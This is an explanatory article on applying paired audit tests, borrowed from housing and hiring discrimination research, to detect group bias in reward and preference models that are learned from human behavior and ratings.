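# Paired tests for bias in preferences learned from human behavior

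## Learned preferences and paired tests of discrimination

A paired test for discrimination gives a decision maker two cases that match in everything that ought to count but differ in a sign of group membership, such as the name on a job application. One pair proves little, since an employer may have chosen at random between two good candidates, but a gap between the groups that persists over hundreds of pairs is hard to attribute to chance. Fair housing groups and social scientists have run tests of this kind on landlords, real estate agents and employers since the 1950s.

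Paired tests also work on software. Many AI systems now contain a model of what people prefer, which engineers train on records of human behavior, such as the routes people drive, the answers they rate highly, and the posts they click. If the people in those records favored some groups over others, the model can learn the same bias, and a paired test is a direct way to look for it.

### Inferring preferences from actions

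Inverse reinforcement learning automates the process of inferring people's preferences from their behavior. For example, if a commuter drives the longer of two routes home every evening, an observer might conclude that she values something about it, perhaps the scenery or the lack of hills. With data on enough drivers and enough evenings, the observer could estimate how many extra minutes people will accept for a nicer view.

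Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. In chess the rule is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. For cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, nobody knows quite what to write. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior of a demonstrator, meaning a person whose choices, ratings or actions serve as evidence of preferences, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces this problem to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts it with behavior cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring their purpose. A machine can use a recovered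 reward function in situations that no demonstrator faced. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

The mathematics treats a person as choosing an action *a* in a state *s*. Write Q(s, a) for the value of that choice: the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows. Real people are inconsistent, so most current methods assume that a person usually, but not always, takes the better action, with a probability proportional to the exponential of Q. It follows that

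log [ P(a in s) / P(a′ in s) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

How often people pick one action over another therefore gives only the difference in value between the two, not the value of either one.

Even with unlimited data, many reward functions fit the same behavior equally well. Economists call this the identification problem. Rawat and Rust describe how to generate the alternatives by taking any function *h* of the state, adding its expected discounted value in the next state to the reward, and subtracting its value in the current state. The new reward implies exactly the same choices in the original environment but can imply different ones if the environment changes, which is when the ambiguity becomes a problem. Beliefs add a further ambiguity, because the value of an action depends on what the person expects to follow from it. A driver who avoids a district may dislike it or may expect traffic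 there, and her route is the same either way. Researchers usually resolve this by assumption, most often that people's expectations match the true probabilities. When people have wrong expectations about groups of people, a method built on that assumption will tend to record the mistake as a preference.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models mostly collect a simpler kind of behavior, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A preference model predicts which of two options people will pick, and a reward model gives a single response, image or action a numerical score. One model usually does both, because developers train most reward models to predict pairwise choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that reward modeling and inverse reinforcement learning address the same broad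 problem, but their methods differ so much that people often treat them as separate fields.

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose response *a* scores 1.5 and response *b* scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer *a* in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores give 50, and a difference of 2 gives about 88. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give about 73, because only the difference enters the formula. The same arithmetic applies to the driver's choice between two routes.

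Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The scores typically come from a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a text into one number. For each recorded comparison, training computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person picked *a* and 1.31 if the person picked *b*. Over many thousands of comparisons, any feature of a response that correlates with being chosen comes to raise the response's score.

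Nothing in this procedure restricts those features to good ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model as a proxy whose score represents whatever aspects of the response the judge used in the given examples. The score tracks accuracy if judges reward it. If they also mark down a certain dialect, the score can track that too, which will make the model look better at predicting their choices.

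Developers then use the finished reward model to train another model. Lambert describes basic reinforcement learning from human feedback in three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward the kinds of responses that scored well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because too much optimization produces text that scores well but reads badly. Training on human preferences is now one of several stages. For mathematics and code, developers often use rewards that a program can check without a human judge.

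Algorithms differ in how they determine whether a score is good. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict the expected score and compares the actual score with that prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no second network. It draws several responses to the same prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so their adjusted values are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first response more likely and the last less likely.

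The division can amplify a small bias. If four responses are equally good, but two score 1.1 and two score 1.0 because of a detail that should not count, the adjusted values are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The gap of 0.1 then determines the whole update, because the scores in the group don't differ for any other reason.

### Testers in housing and hiring

Fair housing organizations devised the paired test to check complaints. When a Black home seeker reported that a landlord had unfairly turned him away, the organization sent a comparable white person to ask about the same apartment. If the landlord offered it to the white visitor, that was powerful evidence in and out of court. Yinger writes in *Closed Doors, Opportunities Lost* that researchers first used the method in the United States in a small 1955 study in Southern California. In 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD)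 used it nationwide, running 3,264 audits in 40 metropolitan areas. HUD reported significant discrimination in sales, rentals or both in nearly all of them. Yinger credits those results with a major role in the 1988 amendments to the Fair Housing Act.

In-person testing takes a lot of organizing. In *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, Oh and Yinger (2015) describe how managers select and train the testers, draw a random sample of advertised homes, and assign similar incomes and households to the two members of each pair. The two then approach the same agent a short time apart, and each fills in a report without consulting the other. HUD has repeated its national paired-testing study three times. In 2012, the share of tests in which the white buyer saw more homes than the Black buyer was 9 percentage points higher than the share in which the Black buyer saw more.

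British sociologists brought the method to hiring. Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, describe a study published by W. W. Daniel in 1968 in which matched actors applied for jobs and housing. The researchers had accepted the actors' union's argument that a good character actor would play an archbishop better than the Archbishop of Canterbury. Critics doubted that any two people, actors or not, could be made equivalent. The sociologist Robin Ward objected in 1969 that testers might, knowingly or not, act in ways that produced evidence of discrimination, and the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman later called the matching of testers the method's Achilles heel.

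Using written applications removes most of that difficulty. In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke answered job advertisements with pairs of letters from invented applicants with matching qualifications. This is a correspondence audit, in which researchers submit written cases that differ only in a sign of group membership and compare the decisions. The researcher controls every word and can publish the letters for others to inspect, and there is no tester whose manner might reveal the test. However, the letters can show only who gets an interview, not what happens during it.

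### Two résumé experiments

The best-known correspondence audit is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). In 2001 and 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Most advertisements received four résumés, two of higher quality and two of lower. Within each quality level, the researchers randomly assigned one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not readily associate with the intended race.

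Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points amounts to 50 percent more callbacks for white names, about the same benefit as eight more years of experience. Higher résumé quality raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for African-American names. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that people with racially distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group.

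A second limit is that an experiment with a handful of applications per job can show that employers on average favor white names, but can hardly identify which employers do. To study that question, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, sampling up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job normally received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name in each pair. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0 percent of those with Black names.

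That average gap, about 2 points, is smaller than the one in 2004, and it varied widely across companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Kline and colleagues could name 23 companies as discriminating while expecting no more than about one in twenty of those findings to be false. The results for gender are more instructive for designing an audit. Some companies favored men and others favored women, and the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. Overall, though, men and women received contacts at about the same rate, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have reported no problem.

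Neither experiment establishes why employers treated the names differently. Economists usually distinguish two explanations, taste-based bias and statistical bias. Taste-based bias means treating a group differently because of a liking or dislike that no information about the individual would remove, as when a shop owner turns away the best applicant because he does not want to work beside someone of her religion. Statistical bias means using group membership to guess something unobserved about the individual, accurately or not, and treating the group differently as a result. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of car insurers that charge men more because men as a group have more accidents. Both kinds produce a gap in a paired test, so telling them apart requires additional evidence and a formal account of what the decision maker believes.

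### When the audited party is a model

Researchers who test employers can send each one only a limited number of applications, and they must keep the employer from noticing the test. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications for this reason. As Riach and Rich point out, two letters to the same firm cannot be word-for-word identical, so researchers vary the wording and rely on chance to even out the differences. These constraints don't apply to a model that scores each text separately. An auditor can submit the same text twice, changing only the name, and repeat this with other names thousands of times in an afternoon, and earlier submissions don't affect later scores. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) describe this as an advantage for the law. A person may not know how they would have decided if one feature of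 the applicant had been different, so asking them gets no reliable answer. With access to an algorithm, one can change the feature and run it.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, applied the résumé experiment to language models acting as recruiters. They took the files of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and changed names, pronouns and a few other details to make eight versions of each. There was one version for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, for a total of 6,408 files. Eight language models rated the candidates from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to white ones. Developers have since replaced those models, so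 the results are out of date, but the same procedure works for newer models.

Reward model scores also provide more information than callbacks. An employer either calls an applicant back or doesn't, and for 83 percent of the advertisements in the 2004 study, employers called no one back, so those cases don't show which name the employer would have ranked higher. A reward model gives every text a numerical score, so even a pair of weak applications that an employer would have rejected yields a measurable difference. The score gap is the average of these differences over many matched pairs.

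A gap in scores is also harder to interpret than a gap in callbacks, such as three fewer interviews per hundred applications. Because a reward model learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, its scores may not be comparable across prompts. Within one prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula converts a score gap into a predicted rate at which people choose one response over the other. For two otherwise equal responses, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a prediction that people will choose the favored version about 55 times in 100.

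## How people's biases enter a learned reward

Suppose raters compare two responses that are identical except for the name signed on them, and they pick the one with a white name slightly more often than the one with a Black name. A reward model trained on their choices might then score the response with the white name 0.2 higher. More data and a larger network will make the estimate of this gap more precise but won't shrink it, because the gap correctly describes the raters' choices.

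To remove the bias, someone has to decide that this part of the raters' behavior was a mistake, which no amount of behavioral data can show on its own.

### One choice, two explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's reasoning, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts from them.

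At least two combinations of reward and planner explain the raters' choices. Let *q* be the quality of the response, which is the same in both versions. In the first explanation, the raters care only about quality, so both versions have a reward of *q*, but the raters misjudge, and their planner adds 0.2 to the version with the white name. In the second, the raters like white names, so the version with the white name has a reward of *q* + 0.2, the other has a reward of *q*, and the planner adds nothing. Both explanations predict the same choices, but the raters would want a machine to drop the 0.2 under the first and keep it under the second.

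Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behavior. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior. The proof assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help. Watching a person in many different environments reduces some of the older ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but it need not reduce this ambiguity between planner and reward.

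Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, but this preference can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The program must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, which sets a rough minimum length. Several absurd explanations come close to that minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and acts that way regardless. In another, the person earns a point for doing exactly what they do. Each needs only a description of the behavior and a few extra lines of code. Reversing a sensible explanation also takes little extra code, because it only requires flipping the sign of the reward and adding a planner that seeks the lowest reward.

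A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, though this is a conjecture. The rest of the argument depends on a programming language in which those few extra lines are short. Someone could invent a language that gave the sensible explanation the shortest description, but they would first need to know which explanation that was.

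People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. If a student misses a deadline, few observers conclude that she wanted to miss it. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions about what others want and how they err. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a machine needs some as well. But these assumptions vary. Studies they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, and that people changed their account of their own values when the order of the questions changed.

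Auditors who test for discrimination usually assume that a name shouldn't count. With this assumption, they can call the gap of 0.2 an error without a theory of how the raters think. But the assumption is about what ought to matter, so no number of ratings could establish it.

### Modeling people's mistakes

A researcher can also assume that people err in specific ways. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and temptation. Its program uses Bayes' rule to infer which combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness are most probable given a person's actions. To model temptation, it divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. Someone who discounts the future this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when the thirtieth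 day arrives.

In one example, a simulated person goes out to eat three times, ending up at a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A method that treats all mistakes as random noise infers a preference for donuts. The program of Evans and colleagues could attribute the donut visits to temptation, and its estimate slightly favored the cafe, with a probability of 0.59. The researchers showed similar routes to 120 people, who also rated temptation as the best explanation. This agreement is reassuring, but it shows only that the program's assumptions match the ones people make about each other, which could be wrong.

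Nobody has a complete list of human errors, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn them from data. They simulated demonstrators who moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some were shortsighted, some were overconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. They trained a neural network to model how the demonstrators turned rewards into actions, then worked backward from actions to rewards. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to assume either that they knew what the demonstrators wanted in some tasks or that the demonstrators were close to optimal.

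Shah and colleagues graded each method by letting a machine act on the inferred values and measuring how much of the achievable reward it collected. Averaged over 12 kinds of demonstrator, learning the demonstrators' errors yielded 86 to 90 percent, compared with 80 percent for assuming random noise and 67 percent for assuming perfect rationality. However, the network planned less precisely than an exact calculation, and they concluded that this imprecision lost more reward than learning the errors gained.

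Their most useful result for an auditor is in an appendix, which also reports how well each method predicted the demonstrators' actions after the walls of the grid had moved. These are the figures for demonstrators who made no mistakes:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Achievable reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Learn rewards and errors together, with no further assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
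| The same, but start from a near-optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Assume a near-optimal planner and calculate exactly | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted behavior best had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, so a developer who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the worst one. The figure in the last row is low partly because several actions were often equally good, and a method could pick a different one from the demonstrator.

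In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with a range of known biases and compared how well an observer could infer their preferences using right and wrong theories of each bias. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behavior altogether. Identifying the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, often did much better. They also found that an observer with the right theory can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. In their driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed she preferred, so the observer could learn almost nothing about that preference. A shortsighted driver left the road to overtake, but only if she cared enough about speed.

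*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exactly which mistakes about the demonstrator the standard methods can tolerate. Methods that assume people are noisily rational tolerate several, but not even a tiny error in the discount rate or in the transition function, which describes what follows from each action. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for equivalent ones, to 1, for opposites. With a tiny error in either the discount rate or the transition function, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, and reward functions 0.5 apart are almost unrelated.

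This worst-case result means that inference goes badly wrong for some reward functions, but simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that a roughly correct theory often does well. The result still matters for discrimination because many stereotypes are mistaken expectations about what will follow from hiring, serving or renting to someone, and even a slight mistake may make the standard methods fail.

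None of these studies simulated prejudice against a group. Most of the errors they did simulate come from planning ahead, and a rater comparing two finished responses does little of that. For ratings, there is a more direct way to calculate how bias passes from the rater to the model.

### From biased labels to a score gap

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) derives a formula for the score gap of a model trained on human judgments with label bias. Label bias is a systematic difference between the judgments and the quality they are meant to record. Let *Y* be an applicant's true quality and *B* the amount that biased judges add or subtract. The training data contain only the sum, *Y* + *B*.

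The derivation has three steps. First, given enough data, a good model predicts the average label among applications with the same features. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

prediction = average quality given the features + average bias given the features.

Second, assume that the judges' bias depends only on the applicant's group. On average they add β_m points for men and β_f points for women, where either number can be negative. The model may have no field for gender, but other features can reveal it. Let π be the probability, given those features, that the applicant is a man. The average bias given the features is then

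π β_m + (1 − π) β_f = β_f + (β_m − β_f) π.

Third, take a matched pair for each application, subtract the prediction for the woman's version from the prediction for the man's version, and average over all applications. The lone β_f appears in both predictions and cancels out, which leaves

score gap = baseline gap + (β_m − β_f) × average change in π.

The baseline gap is the gap the same audit would measure in a model trained on unbiased labels. The middle term is the label bias. The last term is how strongly the cue, the detail that signals a group, shifts the predicted group. None of the label bias shows up in the audit if changing the cue leaves π unchanged, and all of it does if the change moves π from 0 to 1.

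Isley and colleagues tested the formula on 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the applicants' true quality, then added a bias by raising men's scores by an average of *b* points and lowering women's by the same amount. The new scores therefore favored men by 2*b*.

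The model took embeddings as input, long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. The researchers left out the gender field. To make the two versions of each application, they had language models change names, pronouns, titles, words such as "daughter" and "waitress", and references to fraternities and sororities.

Changing these cues raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91 on average, so nearly all of the label bias could come through. The baseline gap was −0.64, which means that a model trained on the officers' original scores rated the women's versions higher. For *b* = 1, the formula gives

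2 × 1 × 0.91 − 0.64 = 1.82 − 0.64 = 1.18.

A man's application would score 1.18 points higher than the same application from a woman. This figure is rough because the baseline has a margin of 0.56 points either way. As the researchers increased *b*, the gaps they measured in trained models broadly followed the formula. At *b* = 2.5, almost no women remained among the top fifth of applicants.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the paired test. At *b* = 0.35, the label bias contributes about 0.64 points, which exactly cancels the baseline. The model would pass the audit even though the labels would favor men by 0.7 points.

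The applications are a second example of models predicting well despite learning bad values. Models that used the full embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than models limited to criteria the officers considered relevant, but predicted the true scores less accurately.

The formula's main assumption, that bias depends only on group, is often false. In the 2004 résumé experiment, a better résumé helped applicants with white names far more than those with African-American names, so the penalty for an African-American name grew with résumé quality. Isley and colleagues also added the bias themselves, in the form that the formula assumes, so the close match is weak evidence of how real admissions officers behave. The formula is only an approximation for reward models trained on pairwise choices, because these models don't predict an average score directly but use a sigmoid to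 convert scores into choice probabilities. Isley and colleagues expect similar patterns when developers train language models on human judgments, but they had not yet confirmed this.

### A gap without biased labels

The model favored women even before anyone had added bias, with a baseline gap of −0.64. This gap may not reflect favoritism by the admissions officers. Once the researchers adjusted for the criteria that the officers considered relevant, men scored 0.17 points higher than women, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

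The second result of Isley and colleagues offers an explanation. For a model that adds up weighted features,

score gap = sum over features of (average shift in the feature when the cue changes × the feature's weight).

Training gives weight to any feature that helps predict the label. A feature may help, for example, because it stands in for relevant information that the model lacks.

Suppose a fair judge adds 2 points for public service, which 60 percent of female applicants and 30 percent of male applicants have done. If the model has no record of public service but can infer gender, its best prediction adds 1.2 points for a woman and 0.6 for a man. Changing the name from a man's to a woman's then raises the score by 0.6 points, so a man who has done public service scores 0.6 points below a woman with the same record. This is statistical bias, and it arises even though the judge is fair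 and the model is right about how common public service is in each group.

Isley and colleagues apply the idea to a hiring algorithm Amazon developed, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain." Most commentators blamed prejudice in the company's past hiring. The published facts fit that explanation, but they also fit another, that the model penalized these résumés because it lacked job-relevant information that happened to correlate with gender.

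Better labels would remove a gap caused by biased labels, but not one caused by missing information. In the admissions data, missing information is the more likely cause, because the baseline gap almost disappeared when the researchers gave the model a broader set of features, including details of past academic performance that the embeddings captured poorly.

### Fast choices and slow ones

The formula takes label bias as given, but developers have some control over it because they choose which behavior the algorithm learns from. A social media company can record how long people pause on a post, whether they click "like," or whether they write a comment. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) argues that some of these behaviors reflect more prejudice than others. Psychologists have found that stereotypes and gut reactions influence quick, automatic behavior more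 than careful decisions, so an algorithm trained on automatic behavior should show more bias.

Agan and colleagues audited two Facebook algorithms: News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a preliminary survey, 300 users said they put more thought into adding a friend than reacting to a post. For the audit, 662 American users shared their screens with a research assistant and went through the first 60 posts in their feeds. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each friend's post, while the assistant noted the friend's apparent race.

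Among posts that users rated equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. The researchers detected no such gap in the friend suggestions of 436 users, and could rule out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.19 places. When they repeated the study with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus with Muslims, posts by friends of the user's own religion appeared 1.11 places higher. They again detected no gap in friend suggestions, but with the smaller sample they could not rule out one of up to 0.84 places.

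The American users' own ratings showed no preference for posts by friends of their own race. In a smaller group of 104 users, same-race friends wrote 45 percent of the ten posts each user most wanted to see, 51 percent of the first ten posts in the feed, and 60 percent of the last ten posts the user had reacted to.

These comparisons are weaker than a matched pair, because posts by different friends differ in more than the author's race. If people's closest friends tend to share their race, and the feed ranks close friends' posts higher for reasons that a 1-to-7 rating doesn't capture, a gap could appear without any racial bias. The researchers checked one version of this objection and found that the gap remained among posts by people outside the family. The contrast between the two algorithms is weaker still, because they differ in many ways besides how much thought users give them. For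 friend suggestions, the researchers also asked users how familiar the suggested person was, not how much they wanted to add that person.

To isolate the effect of haste, Agan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a randomly chosen name that signaled the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, and the others were 1.4 points more likely. The researchers then trained a ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher, and the other ranked them about 1 place higher.

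The results of a second experiment, with 753 white men, did not match the theory's prediction. The own-group advantage was 0.5 points for rushed participants and 0.8 for the others, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Yet the algorithms trained on these choices favored own-group recommendations by 3.3 and 1.9 places, respectively. Agan and colleagues explain that a person's choice of film depends largely on factors no algorithm can predict. An algorithm's predictions average out those factors, so a small effect of the recommender's group makes up a large part of the variation that remains. Ranking then turns small differences in predicted choice rates into whole places on a list.

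This is a good reason to audit the trained model and not just its data. But an algorithm can magnify a chance pattern in the same way as a real one, so the second experiment is poor evidence that haste caused the larger gap. A trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025) describes a larger rerun with two studies of 1,600 white men each. Rushed participants get five minutes in one study and one minute in the other. The registration, last updated in July 2025, gives no results. The design can reliably detect a difference as small as 2.1 points between rushed and unhurried participants, but the difference in the first experiment was only 1.7, so the original effect could be real even if the five-minute study finds nothing.

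### Inferring the mental state behind the behavior

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of the argument. Developers often train an algorithm to predict behavior when they need to infer the mental state behind it, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the developer has to reason backward from the behavior to its cause.

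In one thought experiment, a smart pantry reorders whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so as a compromise he or she keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that the bags empty quickly and orders more of them, then larger ones. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner is unhappy with it.

More data won't help the pantry, just as more echoes won't help a submarine commander who doesn't know the speed of sound in water. Sonar measures how long a sound takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires a physical model of how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound. Kleinberg and colleagues think psychology should provide the equivalent model for human behavior. If radiologists make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift, as one study suggests, an algorithm trained on their diagnoses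 will learn those errors too. A developer who knew how long each radiologist had been working could estimate what the same person would have said when fresh, but as far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers usually don't collect that information.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the psychological theory supplies the normative assumption. Agan and colleagues sketch how a platform might use such an assumption. It could ask a small sample of users what they want to see, learn which kinds of posts get more clicks than those answers predict, and adjust the ranking. Without answers it trusts, it could compare a more automatic behavior, such as pausing on a post, with a less automatic one, such as commenting, and extrapolate toward a fully deliberate choice. Both methods assume that what people say or do on reflection is what they really want.

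### Whether deliberate choices are true preferences

Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and concede that no one can measure true preferences. The definition is easy to defend in cases of temptation. The pantry's owner regrets the Doritos and had already taken steps to limit them. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite randomized experiments in which people who disconnected from social media became happier.

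The definition works less well for prejudice, because people can be prejudiced on reflection too. In both film experiments, the algorithm trained on unhurried choices still favored the participants' own group. If someone dislikes a group even after careful thought, more time won't remove this taste-based bias, and a model that captured the person's deliberate preferences perfectly would include it. Whether a machine should act on such a preference is a separate question.

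People may also misreport their preferences to look good. Agan and colleagues reply that their Facebook users didn't know the study was about race. None of the 50 users they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. To hide a preference, a user would also have had to keep a running count of ratings by race across 60 posts. This is a good argument against deliberate concealment, but users might also rate friends' posts generously out of politeness. Agan and colleagues add that misreporting should have distorted the results for friend suggestions too, which is less convincing because people have little reason to misstate how familiar someone is.

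Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that in predictable settings, people with enough practice can make better judgments automatically than by deliberating. For example, an experienced editor may recognize a bad paragraph at once, then wrongly change her mind after thinking it over. If raters have that kind of skill, making them slow down could reduce prejudice but also make their ratings less accurate.

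None of these experiments involved people who compare responses for a reward model. A developer could run one that does by randomly giving some raters more time per comparison, training a separate reward model on each group's choices, and measuring each model's score gap with the same matched pairs. The developer would need to repeat the training on different samples of raters to guard against the chance patterns that complicate the film experiments. If the gap were consistently smaller for the raters given more time, haste would account for the difference between the groups, and the developer would still have to explain the gap that remained.

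## Making pairs that differ only in group membership

An auditor has to decide which pairs should get equal scores before choosing a cue or editing any text. For example, changing "he" to "she" in a question about a blocked sink should not affect how a reward model scores the answers, but the same change in a question about prostate cancer should.

### Which pairs deserve equal scores

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, made this decision for 2,582 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair differ only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). They come from public collections of health questions, general requests to chatbots and facts about well-known people. Each pair has one of three labels:

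| Label | What good responses do | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Give both people the same advice, with the same depth, tone and assumed ability | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Use the information about the group | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either use the information or ignore it | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

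Only the invariant pairs belong in a test for bias. A gap on a dependent pair may just mean that the model works, since a list of men should score badly when a user asks for notable female filmmakers. On an agnostic pair, nobody can say whether a gap is an error. Dependent and agnostic pairs make up a third of the collection, so an auditor who swapped words in every prompt and averaged the results would mix bias with appropriate differences. In a medical collection, 77 percent of the pairs were invariant, compared with 61 percent in a general one.

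Demir and colleagues developed the labeling rules with domain experts. A pair is dependent if one version is factually impossible, if a correct answer must name different people, if the person's group changes a health risk, or if the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. The labeler must cite the specific content that would differ. One language model wrote the pairs, and another applied the labels and checked that the pairs read naturally.

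Such rules depend on contestable judgments, as Demir and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a woman and a man each ask how to negotiate a salary. Some people would want both to get the same advice, while others would want the woman's advice to mention that some employers react badly to women who negotiate. An auditor who holds the second view would leave this pair out. The labeling model's biases about the groups could also affect which pairs stay in, so people should check at least a sample.

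Auditors can avoid some of these disputes by including every legitimate consideration in the question. The salary-advice questions in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) included the job, the type of company, the city, and the user's education and experience. With these fixed, the user's race and gender should not change the recommended salary.

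### What else a name signals

Names are the traditional cue for group membership, and researchers usually check them by asking people what race each name suggests. A name that passes this check can still signal many other things. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) reports ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names, and ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names associated with the same race and gender. Two auditors who each pick a typical Black woman's name may therefore test different things.

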